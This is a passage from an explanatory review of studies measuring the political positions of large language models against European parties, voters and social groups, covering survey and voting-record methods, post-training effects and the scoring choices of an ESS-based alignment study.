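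Chen and colleagues also gave the models the name of the party that had supposedly proposed a motion, without changing the motion's text. Support tended to fall when the named party was conservative or radical right, most consistently with GPT-4o mini. These models' distance from the right is therefore partly a reaction to party names. That reaction did not cause the main result, because that test included no party names.

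Motions cover far more subjects than a questionnaire, but votes are an imperfect record of what a party believes. Governing parties may vote against an opposition motion they like to keep their coalition together. A model that tends to output "for" will also match more of the votes of the parties that support the most motions, whatever their ideology.

### Placing models on the Chapel Hill map

Agreement scores still don't separate the two dimensions. To do that, Chen and colleagues used the parties' economic and GAL–TAN scores from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey. No expert has rated the language models, so their positions have to come from their votes, in three steps:

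1. Take the parties' votes and their expert scores, and fit a regression that predicts the scores from the votes. The method, partial least squares, looks for patterns of voting that go together with the expert scores.
2. Check it by leaving out one party at a time and predicting its position from the others. Votes recovered at least 81 per cent of the variation in the expert scores.
3. Enter a model's votes into the same equation and read off its predicted position.

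In Norway, the models were close to the green and left-wing parties, much as the agreement scores would suggest. In the Netherlands, they scored 5 to 6 on GAL–TAN, which runs from 0 (GAL) to 10 (TAN). GroenLinks–PvdA and the Party for the Animals are at about 1 to 2, so although the models had often agreed with these parties, they are closer to the Christian democratic CDA on this map.

The models might really be moderate on cultural questions. DENK, one of the four parties they agreed with most, is moderate or mildly traditional on GAL–TAN, and Chen and colleagues don't list the SP among the strongly GAL parties either. But the projection could also place a model near the middle because its votes are inconsistent, even if it has no moderate opinions. Suppose a GAL party is at 1 and votes with no political pattern give a predicted position of 5. A model that follows the party on half of the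 motions and votes at random on the rest would agree with it on 75 per cent of all motions. The random votes roughly cancel out in the equation, so the model's predicted position would be 3. If it followed the party on only 30 per cent of motions, it would still agree 65 per cent of the time, and its predicted position would be 3.8.

The economic scores suggest that this happened. The Dutch models scored 4 to 6, which Chen and colleagues describe as centre-left, though it is also the middle of the scale. If these models shared the SP's outlook, left-wing on the economy and less liberal on culture, they should have scored clearly to the left on the economy, but they are near the middle on both dimensions. In Spain the models form a diagonal line across the map, as they would if they all followed one voting pattern with different degrees of consistency.

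The check in the second step can't rule this out, because it tested the equation only on parties, whose members vote together and whose votes follow familiar alliances. A better check would be to enter artificial voters with known positions and known amounts of random error, or to count agreement only on motions about immigration, gender and similar issues. Until someone does this, the Dutch map is weak evidence that models are culturally moderate, because the projection probably accounts for much of the result.

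### Principles and concrete decisions

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) tests 66 much newer models on Smartvote, a 75-question Swiss voting-advice questionnaire, and compares their answers with those of 184 members of the National Council, the lower house of parliament. The models clustered tightly to the left of the average member. They agreed most with the social democrats (SP) and the Greens, and least with the national-conservative SVP. But on a map of members' answers, they were nearest to the Green Liberals and the centrist party Die Mitte. As in the Netherlands, the models look more moderate on the map than in the agreement scores, which raises a different doubt about their leftward lean.

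The lean varied by subject. The models were significantly left of the members in nine of thirteen policy categories, but not on security, foreign policy, ethics, or democracy and the media. Barmettler also cites a 2024 study by Ceron and colleagues, which found left-leaning answers on the environment and welfare but right-leaning ones on law and order.

Barmettler then asked nine leading models to vote in 48 Swiss referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost every question in the main test. The other eight, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, generally agreed most with centrist parties. Their agreement with Die Mitte was 22 percentage points higher than with the SP, whereas on Smartvote it had been 4 points lower.

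Barmettler's preferred explanation is caution. Left-wing parties tend to recommend change, so a model that is less likely to approve new laws will agree with them less often, even if it shares their principles. Grok voted yes in only 3 of the 48 referendums and Mistral Large in 8, and both rejected conservative proposals about as often as progressive ones.

Another possible explanation is that the models may have memorised the referendum results from their training text. GPT-5.4 picked the winning side in 97.9 per cent of the referendums. Centrist parties are on the winning side of most Swiss votes, so a model that repeated past results would look centrist. Barmettler found no significant drop in accuracy on votes held after a model's release, but the two models with published figures, Command A and Llama 4 Maverick, had only eight such votes each, too few to rule out memorisation, particularly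 for the newest models.

The referendums also used yes-or-no answers instead of Smartvote's four options, which generally lowers agreement. Barmettler argues that this alone could not change which party comes first. The result is still a reason to expect a model to lean less when it judges a particular law than when it responds to a general principle. The questionnaire results are more relevant for comparisons with the ESS, because the ESS also asks mostly general questions.

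### Wording and language

In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) tried to build a measure that depends less on wording. They took statements from the World Values Survey and from the Political Compass, a popular online test with little documentation of how it was developed. They gave 11 models 89 statements, each in three versions: the original, a rewording and one with the opposite political meaning. Each version came with ten introductions, such as "Please give your opinion on the provided statement", making 30 combinations per statement. Most introductions let the model answer in its own words, and a separate program classified each answer as agreeing, disagreeing or neutral.

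For left-wing and right-wing statements separately, they subtracted the share of answers that disagreed from the share that agreed. The measure combines the two:

Bias = (net agreement with the right − net agreement with the left) ÷ 2

Suppose a model agrees with 70 per cent of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20 per cent, a net agreement of 0.5. It agrees with 30 per cent of right-wing statements and disagrees with 60 per cent, a net agreement of −0.3. Its bias is (−0.3 − 0.5) ÷ 2, or −0.4, on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right). A model that agrees with everything scores 0, so a general tendency to agree doesn't count as bias.

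No model was clearly on the right. Models with post-training leaned about as far left on economic statements as on cultural ones, although GPT-4 was close to the centre. Larger Llama and Falcon models were no further left than smaller ones. These results are some of the best evidence on the two dimensions separately, but the models date from 2024 or earlier.

The Political Compass exaggerated the lean of several models, especially GPT-3.5. Changing the wording of a statement could even reverse a model's answer on the same theme. GPT-3.5 agreed that people who refuse available work should not expect society's support, but also that government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone. Many people would agree with both statements, so it is hard to infer a position on welfare from either one alone.

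The language of the test adds further uncertainty. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave the Political Compass to five models, including GPT-5.2, in English, Spanish and French. Switching from English to Spanish or French reversed which model was further left in four or five of the ten possible pairs, though some of the models scored almost the same to begin with. Other translations and another questionnaire also produced differences between languages, but these were sometimes larger or smaller, or in the opposite direction. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite contrary evidence from Weeber and colleagues, who found very few differences across five Western European languages using 239 statements from voting-advice questionnaires.

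All this makes it unwise to rank models by ideology or give any of them an exact position. The general direction is less in doubt, and it also appears when models write at length. In *An Analysis of AI Political Preferences from a European Perspective*, Rozado asked 24 models for policy recommendations for the European Union. Another model, GPT-4o mini, judged more than 80 per cent of the answers to contain left-leaning proposals. On housing, chatbots often recommended social housing and rent control. Using a language model as the judge may introduce its own bias, but these housing proposals are recognisably on the economic left.

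The lean can differ when a test names politicians or asks for advice. *LLMs' Leaning in European Elections* (2025) had models choose between a left-wing and a right-wing candidate in various countries. They mostly chose the left, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly preferred Giorgia Meloni in Italy. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) found that Gemini, when advising German voters, recommended the AfD more often than a standard method of matching voters to parties did.

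Developers tend to test models for even-handedness rather than measure their political positions. In late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published tests of even-handedness in conversation, mainly on American politics. Anthropic's test gives a model pairs of requests from opposing political sides and checks whether it helps with both equally well. A model could write equally good essays for and against a wealth tax and still favour redistribution in a questionnaire, so a good result does not show where it stands on European political dimensions.

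### What post-training changes

The best evidence on the origin of these positions comes from comparing models before and after post-training. Faulborn and colleagues did this for three open model families, Falcon, Llama and Mistral. The base models, which had only been trained to predict text, were near the centre. The versions trained to follow instructions were further left in all three families. Rozado found the same difference in open-ended policy recommendations, although there the base models were already slightly left of centre.

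Each pair starts from the same pre-trained model, so post-training must account for the change in answers. The size of the political shift is harder to judge because base models often reply incoherently, and incoherent answers average out near the centre, as random votes do on the Chapel Hill map. The base version of Llama 2 7B landed moderately on the left with one introduction and far to the right with another. Post-training may partly bring out a lean that the base model's answers were too erratic to show.

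*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), is an early study of the change that looked at social groups as well as ideology. It used 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center surveys to compare nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the US public and with 60 groups within it. Santurkar and colleagues recorded the probability a model gave to each answer option, rather than making it pick one, and compared these probabilities with the spread of answers among people.

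Their measure takes account of how far apart the options are. For each question, W is the smallest total distance by which one would have to shift the model's probabilities to reproduce the group's answers, and N is the number of options:

Agreement = average of 1 − W ÷ (N − 1)

Suppose a question has four options. A model puts all its probability on "a great deal", while a group splits evenly between that and the next option, "a fair amount". Half of the model's probability has to move one step to match the group's answers, so W is 0.5 and the agreement is 1 − 0.5 ÷ 3, or about 0.83.

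The base models were closest to people with lower incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's post-trained models were closest to liberal, well-educated and wealthier people, and many of the groups they matched best were not religious. On some topics, such as religion, these models were closer to conservatives. Their answers also varied much less than the base models' answers. Text-davinci-003 often assigned more than 99 per cent of the probability to a single answer, including approval of President Joe Biden, so it resembled a caricature of liberals more than the range of opinions liberals hold.

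AI21's post-trained model, by contrast, still resembled the base models. Post-training therefore doesn't always produce the shift, and something about OpenAI's post-training must have mattered. The models in this study are long obsolete, and its groups are American. Liberal graduates in the United States differ from green voters in Germany, so these results suggest what to look for in Europe but can't show that it exists there.

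### Why the lean is to the left

One explanation is that models may pick up the views of the people who rate their answers. Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups closest to OpenAI's models resembled the workers whose ratings the company had used. OpenAI described these workers as mostly young and college-educated, with almost none over 65. People over 65 were also among the groups that all nine models matched poorly.

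Raters in Europe may be unrepresentative in similar ways. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports the party preferences of people in the United States and Germany who rated model answers for research. The raters included 135 supporters of the German Greens and 28 of the AfD, although the AfD won nearly twice as many votes as the Greens in the 2025 federal election.

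Raters' opinions may have caused the lean, but this is unproven. Raters follow a developer's instructions and mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, accurate or harmful, so their politics may have little effect. The explanation also fits newer models less well, because automated systems now do some of the rating. A fair test would be to train copies of one model on ratings from politically different groups and compare the results.

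Experiments show that further training can move a model's politics in either direction. Rozado made a "Rightwing GPT" by training a chatbot on politically skewed text, and its recommendations emphasised markets, competition and nuclear energy. Weeber and colleagues found that political training in English alone changed a model's answers by almost the same amount in German, French, Spanish and Italian. Choices made for English-speaking users could therefore affect what Europeans read in their own languages. Neither experiment shows what the developers of commercial models did.

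Another explanation is the text that models learn from. Exler and colleagues think this is the most likely source, but they did not test it. A reader of Rozado's article suggested more specifically that people who want governments to do more also write more policy recommendations, so a model asked for recommendations will imitate them. This could explain the open-ended results, but it hardly explains why models agree with left-wing statements in a questionnaire.

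A shortage of right-wing or working-class opinion in the training text would not fully explain the skew either. In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, Jahanparast, Hong and Chang examined models' internal activity for information about 22 demographic groups. Predictions based on that activity matched people's answers 52 to 66 per cent better than the models' own output did. The models had learned more about what different groups think than their output showed, and much of the loss occurred in the final step, which turns internal activity into words.

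Any explanation of models' political positions has to account for the similarity between models from different companies. Barmettler found that leading models from 19 families agreed with one another on Smartvote more than politicians of the same party did. Whether a model was Chinese or Western, open or closed, made no detectable difference. Barmettler takes this as a sign that post-training matters more than the text models are first trained on. But Chinese and Western developers may also use much of the same web text or train their models on one another's output, which could also explain the similarity. Most developers publish neither their training text nor the ratings they use in post-training, so outsiders can't yet determine how much each stage contributes.

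## Turning cleavage research into predictions

Researchers need to know the positions of both the groups and the model to predict which groups' views the model's answers will match. This calculation draws on two theories that Hooghe and Marks present as competitors. The idea of measuring distance comes from spatial theory, which treats voters as individuals who pick the party nearest to their own views. The groups' positions come from cleavage theory, which explains why people with similar schooling or work tend to hold similar views.

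### A worked example

*Electoral Competition in Europe's New Tripolar Political Space* (Oesch and Rennwald, 2017) places occupational classes on an economic and a cultural dimension. Socio-cultural professionals, who work in health care, education, welfare and the media, favour redistribution and are culturally liberal. Managers are also fairly liberal culturally but are pro-market. Production workers favour redistribution and are culturally conservative, while small-business owners are also culturally conservative but pro-market. In survey data from nine Western European countries, production workers' support for the left was associated with their economic attitudes, and their support for the radical right with their cultural attitudes.

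The positions below are invented, with exaggerated differences to make the arithmetic clear. On the economic scale, 0 is most in favour of redistribution and 10 is most in favour of free markets. On the cultural scale, 0 is the GAL end and 10 is the TAN end. The model is at (3, 3), and a group's distance from it is the economic gap plus the cultural gap.

| Group | Position (economic, cultural) | Distance, both scales equal | Distance, culture counted three times |
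|---|---|---|---|
| Socio-cultural professionals | (4, 3) | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Managers | (7, 4) | 4 + 1 = 5 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Production workers | (3, 7) | 0 + 4 = 4 | 0 + 12 = 12 |
| Small-business owners | (7, 7) | 4 + 4 = 8 | 4 + 12 = 16 |

If the four groups are the same size, the average distance is 4.5 when the two scales count equally. Managers are then under-represented and production workers are not. When culture counts three times as much as the economy, the average rises to 9 and production workers are under-represented instead of managers, although no one's views have changed. Workers are already further away than managers once culture counts more than one and a third times as much as the economy.

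The example also shows why "models lean left" is not enough for a prediction. Averaged over the two scales, models at (1, 5) and (5, 1) are as far left as the one at (3, 3). With equal scales, the model at (1, 5) is closest to production workers, while the model at (5, 1) is twice as far from them and closest to socio-cultural professionals. If models were as moderate as the Dutch voting map suggested, say at (5, 5), their distances to the four groups would be 3, 3, 4 and 4, so there would be little skew to find.

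Members of a group disagree with one another, which can put the group further from the model than its average position suggests. A model's position also varies by language and topic. *Clash of Languages* (2026) compared models' positions in 16 languages on 14 topics and found that two languages could be far apart on one topic but close together, or in the opposite order, on another. A prediction is therefore safest when the evidence about the model comes from the same topics and language as the survey.

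### How much each dimension counts

In a survey, the weight of each dimension depends largely on how many questions it gets. Wightman and colleagues selected 47 questions from the ESS. One is about the government reducing income differences, while twelve are about gay and lesbian people (three), gender (eight) or whether children should learn obedience (one). The two groups overlap somewhat, because two of the gender questions, on fines for unequal pay and on equal parental leave, also concern the state's power over employers. Six more questions are about climate change, and none is about immigration.

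Most of the remaining questions belong to neither dimension. Five measure trust in people and institutions, and 21 are the short portraits that measure personal values. A few portraits, such as the one of a person who follows customs, nearly fit GAL–TAN. Others, such as the one of a person who likes surprises, have no obvious connection to party politics.

With this mix of questions, production workers should look much further from a GAL model than managers do, even if the model shares the workers' view of redistribution. The mix also makes income hard to interpret. Cleavage research implies that rich people should be further from a model that favours redistribution, but one question on redistribution has little effect on an average of 47. Rich people also tend to have more education, which should bring them closer on the cultural questions. That alone could make them closer overall.

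Voters give more weight to the dimension that worries them more. *Left-Authoritarians and Policy Representation in Western Europe* (Lefkofridi, Wagner and Willmann, 2014) studied people who agree with left-wing parties on the economy and with right-wing parties on culture. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were ever to vote for each party. For someone worried about the economy but not immigration, the statistical model predicted a score of about 4.1 for a left-liberal party and 2.0 for a right-authoritarian one. For someone worried about immigration but not the economy, the scores were 2.8 and 4.4. An agreement score doesn't weight questions this way, so it may place a worker who cares mostly about wages far from a language model that is close to them on wages.

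### Left-wing on the economy, conservative on culture

Political scientists call people with this combination of views, such as the production workers in the example, left-authoritarian. "Authoritarian" here refers to traditional or restrictive views on culture and does not imply support for dictatorship. Left-authoritarians are the hardest group to place on a single left–right scale.

Left-authoritarian voters are also numerous. Lefkofridi and colleagues used a 2009 survey of Western European voters and classified only people with clear views on both dimensions. Of all respondents, 22.3 per cent were left-authoritarian, 22.8 per cent right-authoritarian, 10.4 per cent left-liberal and 7 per cent right-liberal. But they found no clearly left-authoritarian party when they placed parties on the same dimensions using expert ratings from 2006; the Danish Social Democrats came closest.

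The exact share is uncertain because agreeing was the conservative answer to all four cultural questions, so people who tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out would look authoritarian. To allow for this, Lefkofridi and colleagues loosened the cut-off for counting someone as culturally liberal, which enlarged the two liberal groups, but they left the cut-off for authoritarians unchanged. They also found almost no correlation between voters' economic and cultural views (−0.01), which fits two separate dimensions. But the answers to their economic questions were barely consistent with one another, and a scale that noisy would correlate weakly with almost anything.

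Hillen and Steiner (2019), in *Citizens with economically left-wing and culturally right-wing views vote less*, studied what happens when no party offers this combination of views, which they call left-authoritarian. In 2006, 8 of 14 Western European countries had no such party. Left-authoritarian citizens were less likely to vote than people in the middle, and they trusted politicians, parties and parliaments less than any other group did. In Finland, the left-authoritarian Finns Party rose from 4.1 per cent of the vote in 2007 to 19.1 per cent in 2011, and the difference in turnout was no longer statistically detectable. The timing supports the idea that some of these citizens had stayed home because they lacked a party that shared their views, although other things also changed in Finland between those elections.

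Baumgartner, in *Is Germany going authoritarian-left?*, estimates that the group's share fell in most Western European countries between 2009 and 2019, though the later figures come from similar but not identical questions. Baumgartner also notes that the shortage of parties is mainly a Western European problem. Social democrats in Bulgaria and Slovakia, for example, have run on culturally authoritarian platforms.

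More recent work divides the cultural dimension. *Why No Left-Authoritarian Parties?* (Kitschelt and Rehm, 2026) argues that such parties are rare partly because their potential voters disagree. Some are authoritarian about social order but open to immigration, some want less immigration but are otherwise libertarian, and some are conservative on both. *Voting for the Bündnis Sahra Wagenknecht (BSW) from a Policy Space Perspective* (Steiner and Hillen) also separates a transnational dimension, which includes immigration, from a morality dimension.

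This limits any test based on the ESS questions that Wightman and colleagues chose. A voter who wants generous pensions, gay adoption and closed borders would look close to a left-liberal model, because no question would reveal their disagreement over borders. A voter who welcomes immigrants but wants obedient children and traditional families would look distant from that model. The test can therefore show whether models follow the moral side of the cultural divide, but it can show much less about immigration, which many researchers put at the centre of that divide.

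### Four explanations for a skew

The *cleavage hypothesis* is that models' answers fall near the GAL end, so people's agreement with them varies with education and with membership in the groups associated with it. Hooghe and Marks expect education to determine where occupations, and men and women, fall on the new divide. If they are right, gaps in agreement by occupation and gender should narrow when researchers compare people with the same education.

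The simpler *status hypothesis* is that models resemble people with advantages of any kind, perhaps because those people write more of the text that models learn from or have more influence over how developers train them. If so, models should resemble people with more education and also people with higher incomes, even though education and income are associated with opposite political leanings among voters.

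According to the *country hypothesis*, models resemble the people of certain countries, often described as WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialised, Rich and Democratic). Differences between groups would then be a by-product of where each group lives. Scholars of values disagree about how plausible this is. Wightman and colleagues cite Fischer and Schwartz, who found that values vary much more within countries than between them, and Akaliyski and colleagues, who argue that nations are powerful cultural units.

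The *answer-scale hypothesis* is that the skew comes mostly from how people and models use answer scales, rather than from their values. Some people tend to choose the ends of a scale and others avoid them. A model that always answers at the midpoint will agree most with people who avoid the ends, whatever the question. A model that answers at random will also be closer to moderate respondents. On a scale from 1 to 5, a model that picks each option equally often is on average 1.2 points from a person who answers 3 and 2 points from a person who answers 5.

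The table lists who should be closer to the models under each hypothesis. The cleavage column assumes a model that is left of centre on the economy and near the GAL end on culture.

| Characteristic | Cleavage | Status | Country | Answer scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Graduates, by a wide margin | Graduates | Little gap within countries | Depends on answer style |
| Income | Poorer people on redistribution; little gap on culture at equal education | Richer people | Little gap within countries | Depends on answer style |
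| Occupation | Socio-cultural professionals; workers and small-business owners far away | Managers and professionals alike; workers far away | Little gap within countries | Depends on answer style |
| Generation | Younger people, with a wider education gap among them | People at the peak of their careers | Little gap within countries | Depends on answer style |
| Gender | Women, especially young graduates | Men, or no gap | Little gap within countries | Depends on answer style |
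| Place | City dwellers, mostly because of education | People in richer areas, urban or rural | Little gap within countries | Depends on answer style |
| Religion | People without a religion | No gap at equal status | Denominations common in the favoured countries | Depends on answer style |

The status hypothesis supports only weak predictions about age and gender, and its entries for them are based on who tends to earn more. More than one explanation can be true at once. For example, graduates might be closer to models because of their cultural views, while Swedes of every education level might still be closer than Bulgarians.

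### What would count against each

The cleavage and status hypotheses both predict an education gap, so that gap alone can't distinguish them, but occupation can help. If managers were closer to the models than teachers and nurses on the cultural questions, that would be hard to reconcile with the cleavage hypothesis. An education gap as wide on liking surprises as on gay adoption would also be hard to reconcile with it, because the cause would then have to be something broader than GAL–TAN.

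*Issue politicization and social class* (Ares, 2022) compared attitudes to redistribution, immigration, gay rights and European integration in 27 European countries. On three of the four issues, social classes were further apart where parties disagreed more about the issue. The data can't establish whether parties cause the division or respond to it, but the prediction is the same either way. If the models' skew follows a cleavage, it should be wider where parties disagree about cultural questions and narrower in countries such as Portugal and Ireland, where they have differed less. A skew of the same size everywhere would count against the cleavage hypothesis.

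The status hypothesis would fail if income made no difference among people with the same education, or if poorer people were closer to the models on redistribution. It would also be weakened if well-paid builders were generally further from the models than modestly paid teachers.

The decisive test of the country hypothesis compares people within the same country. If graduates and non-graduates there differ as much as they do in the pooled data, geography can't explain the education gap. Differences between countries need a separate test, because countries contain different mixes of people. If those differences mostly disappeared after researchers adjusted for education, age, religion and other characteristics, nationality itself would explain little of them.

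In *Communist legacies and left authoritarianism*, Pop-Eleches and Tucker used 157 surveys from 88 countries and found that left-authoritarian attitudes are more common in post-communist countries. A GAL model would therefore be further from Eastern Europeans than from Western Europeans even if it had no connection to any particular country, which weakens an east-west gap as evidence for the country hypothesis. The cleavage hypothesis implies that this distance is concentrated in the cultural questions. If it were just as large for trust in strangers or the wish to be rich, the country hypothesis would be the better explanation.

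Researchers can test the answer-scale hypothesis with an imaginary model that always picks the midpoint and so has no opinions. If ranking groups by their closeness to this model gives the same order as ranking them by their closeness to the real ones, the ranking may reflect only how people fill in questionnaires. The hypothesis becomes much less plausible if the rankings differ, or if a group uses the scale the same way on two topics but is close to the models on one and far from them on the other.

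## How to measure a model's agreement with social groups

Testing these hypotheses requires a survey of people, a model's answers to the same questions and a rule for comparing the two. Wightman and colleagues made choices at each step that limit what their results can show about cleavages. Most of these choices are standard, so similar studies share the same strengths and weaknesses.

### The people, the models and the prompts

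Round 11 of the ESS interviewed people aged 15 and over in 29 European countries and Israel. Wightman and colleagues compared all 50,116 respondents by country of residence and by fifteen characteristics. Six are economic or close to it: education, occupation, main activity, income, how people feel about their household's income, and financial difficulties in childhood. The others are gender, generation, religious denomination, religiosity, membership of the ethnic majority, immigration background, type of place, interest in politics and time spent online. The characteristics don't include party choice, so the study can link groups to values, but linking either to parties requires other research.

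Income is missing for 20.8 per cent of respondents, time online for 22.5 per cent and occupation for 12.3 per cent, and people who don't report their income may differ from those who do. Wightman and colleagues weighted the respondents to make each country's sample representative, but they did not weight countries by population, so Greece, with 2,757 respondents, counts for slightly more than Germany, with 2,420. This keeps a few large countries from deciding the result, but the pooled sample does not represent the European population as a whole.

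The ten models came from four developers:

- OpenAI (United States): GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5
- Anthropic (United States): Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7
- DeepSeek (China): V3 and V4
- Mistral (France): Mistral Large, and Mistral Medium 3.5 at two levels of reasoning effort, which count as two models

Newer models already exist, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were not part of the comparison.

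Each model received every question 20 times, in English and with the same wording. The prompt asked for a whole number and explained what the lowest and highest numbers meant. A set of rules turned longer replies into numbers, which matched a human reader's for 97.6 per cent of the 127 replies checked. The most common of the 20 answers counted as the model's answer.

The prompt labelled only the two ends of the scale. People who answer the income question see labels for all five answers, and the third is "neither agree nor disagree". The missing labels probably matter more for the 21 portraits of imaginary people. The fourth of the six answers there is "a little like me", but a model given only the end labels would probably treat 4 as a mild no.

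### From answers to scores

For one person, one model and one question, the score is:

Score = 1 − (distance between the two answers ÷ number of answer options)

The income question runs from 1 ("agree strongly") to 5 ("disagree strongly"). If a model answers 2 and a respondent answers 4, the distance is 2 and the score is 1 − 2 ÷ 5, or 0.6. Identical answers score 1. Answers at opposite ends are four points apart and score 0.2, the lowest possible score on a five-point question. On the ESS trust scale, which has eleven options from 0 to 10, the lowest possible score is about 0.09.

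In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) divide the distance between two sets of answers by the number of options minus one, as Santurkar and colleagues did, so answers at opposite ends of the scale score 0. A score of 0.7 doesn't mean the same in a study that scales the distance differently.

A person's alignment score with a model is the average over all questions, and a group's score is the average over its members. These averages depend heavily on the model. They ranged from 0.581 for GPT-5.5 to 0.745 for Claude Opus 4.7 across the whole sample. To compare groups, Wightman and colleagues subtracted each model's overall average from the group's average with that model, and then took the mean over the ten models:

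Deviation = mean over models of (group's score − whole sample's score)

Suppose a group scores 0.57 with a model that averages 0.60, and 0.73 with a model that averages 0.74. Its deviations are −0.03 and −0.01, and its mean deviation is −0.02, so the group is under-represented.

The mean gives all ten models equal weight, although the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models gave similar answers and so are not fully independent. A mean near zero can also hide disagreement between models, when a group is close to some and far from others. The published charts make this disagreement visible by showing each model separately.

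Deviations are small numbers that are easier to interpret as scale points, which are calculated by multiplying the deviation by the number of answer options. The gap between people who are most and least comfortable with their household's income is 0.0385, or about 0.19 of a point on a five-point question. This is as if roughly one person in five in the least comfortable group were one step further from the model. The same average could come from a similar gap on every question, or from a gap of almost a full point on ten five-point questions and no gap on the other 37. The average can't distinguish these cases, which would have very different political meanings.

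Statistical significance is little help in judging the size of a gap between groups. With 50,116 respondents, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a model's overall average is only about 0.001 wide, so even a politically trivial gap between two large groups can be statistically significant.

### What distance hides

Groups with the same average opinion can have different scores. If a model answers 2, a group that unanimously answers 3 scores 0.8, while one that splits evenly between 1 and 5 scores 0.6. A low score may therefore reflect disagreement within a group more than the model's distance from the group's average opinion.

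The score also doesn't show the direction of a disagreement. A group whose members all answer 1 also scores 0.8 with this model. On the income question, strong supporters of redistribution and people with no firm view would look equally close to the model. An under-represented group could be to the left or the right of a model, and only the answers to each question show which.

The score also doesn't show whether a model's opinions go together in the same way as a group's. In human surveys, for example, people who want religion to play a larger role in society are often more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) measured such links by giving four small models the World Values Survey many times and checking which answers rose and fell together. With one set-up, a Mistral model's average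 answers were about as close to Americans' as those of another Western country. But the links between its answers differed from Americans' far more than any two of the national populations in the study differed from each other. This matters for cleavages because each side of a divide holds a set of views that go together, and a model can match a group's average answers closely without reproducing those links.

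### Models that answer in the middle

The score is higher for models that choose middle answers. If people's answers are spread evenly over a five-point scale, a model that always answers 3 scores 0.76 and one that always answers 1 scores 0.6, whatever the question.

A tendency to answer at the midpoint probably helped the models with the highest averages, Claude Opus 4.7, Mistral Large and Claude Opus 4.6. Wightman and colleagues name Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large as having this tendency in the main text, but Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large in the appendix. Either way, a high overall score is poor evidence that a model represents Europeans well.

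Wightman and colleagues checked in two ways whether answer style also distorts the comparisons between groups. First, they compared how far each respondent's answers were from the middle of the scale with that person's alignment scores. People who gave more extreme answers had clearly lower alignment with Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large. Second, they calculated each group's deviation for the imaginary midpoint model. Groups differed in how close they were to this model, but not in the same pattern as with the real models. They conclude that answer style can't explain their main findings, though it may contribute to the results for some groups.

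This is good evidence that the answer-scale hypothesis is not a complete explanation. It doesn't show how much of any particular gap would remain without differences in answer style, because Wightman and colleagues compared the two patterns but did not adjust the scores. The imaginary model is also an imperfect stand-in for a cautious real one. The 21 portrait questions have six answers and no middle option, so a real model has to lean one way or the other.

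### Which questions count

Wightman and colleagues included every ESS question about values and opinions that was not specific to a country. This rule probably explains why none of the 47 questions is about immigration, since most ESS questions on that topic concern its effects on the respondent's own country and whom that country should admit. The closest question is whether European unification should go further or has already gone too far, so the study can test the moral side of the cultural divide but not the transnational cleavage.

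The question on redistribution also has little weight. If two groups differed by a full point in their distance from a model on that one question, their average scores would differ by 0.2 ÷ 47, or about 0.004. This is one ninth of the gap by household finances.

The portraits and the questions on trust make up more than half of the list, and they can create gaps between groups that don't disagree about politics. For example, if well-off people trust strangers more than poorer people do, and models give fairly trusting answers, well-off people will be closer to the models even if both groups agree about taxes and gay rights. Three of the six climate questions also have little to do with values, because they call for predictions, such as whether governments in enough countries will act. A convinced environmentalist who expects governments to fail could therefore be far from a model that gives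 optimistic answers.

Separate scores for GAL–TAN questions, redistribution, trust and personal values would remove much of this ambiguity. Anyone could calculate them, since the survey data are public and Wightman and colleagues have published their code.

### Questions that models refuse

Refusals narrow the list further. Claude Opus 4.7 refused or gave an unusable reply 20.8 per cent of the time, GPT-5.2 did so 12.2 per cent of the time and Mistral Large only 0.8 per cent. To compare all ten models on the same material, Wightman and colleagues dropped any question that even one model failed to answer in all 20 attempts. This removed eight items out of 53. (There are more items than questions because the ESS worded three climate questions in three ways and gave each respondent one version.)

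One of the dropped questions asked people to place themselves on a left–right scale, and another asked how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment. People avoided these too, with 14.9 and 13.2 per cent of respondents, respectively, giving no answer. Most of the other dropped questions were about controversial topics or particular institutions. A GAL–TAN skew should be easiest to see in questions about cultural controversies, so dropping them may make the skew look smaller than it is.

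The rule also lets one model's missing answers remove a question for every model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to answer seven of the 53 items, which removed them for the other nine models as well. A new model with different safety training could change the question list, and with it every group's score, without any change in the other models' answers or in public opinion. A model needed only one usable answer out of 20 for a question to count as answered. Few questions can have depended on this, because the models averaged between 17.6 and 20 usable answers on the 45 remaining items.

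### Chance variation in the answers

Some models also answered the same question differently across attempts. On average, about five of DeepSeek V4's 20 answers to a question differed from its most common one, compared with one for Claude Opus 4.6. When a model's answers vary, which one is most common can depend on chance.

To find out how much this mattered, Wightman and colleagues simulated repeating the study 5,000 times. Each time, they drew 20 answers at random from each model's 20 real ones, allowing the same answer to be drawn more than once, and took the most common answer again. They also drew a new sample of respondents in the same way and recalculated every score.

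The models' overall scores varied considerably, and DeepSeek V4's could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.594 to 0.650. The groups' deviations varied little, because a changed answer tends to raise or lower many people's scores together. Wightman and colleagues therefore attach little meaning to any single alignment score but consider the differences between groups stable.

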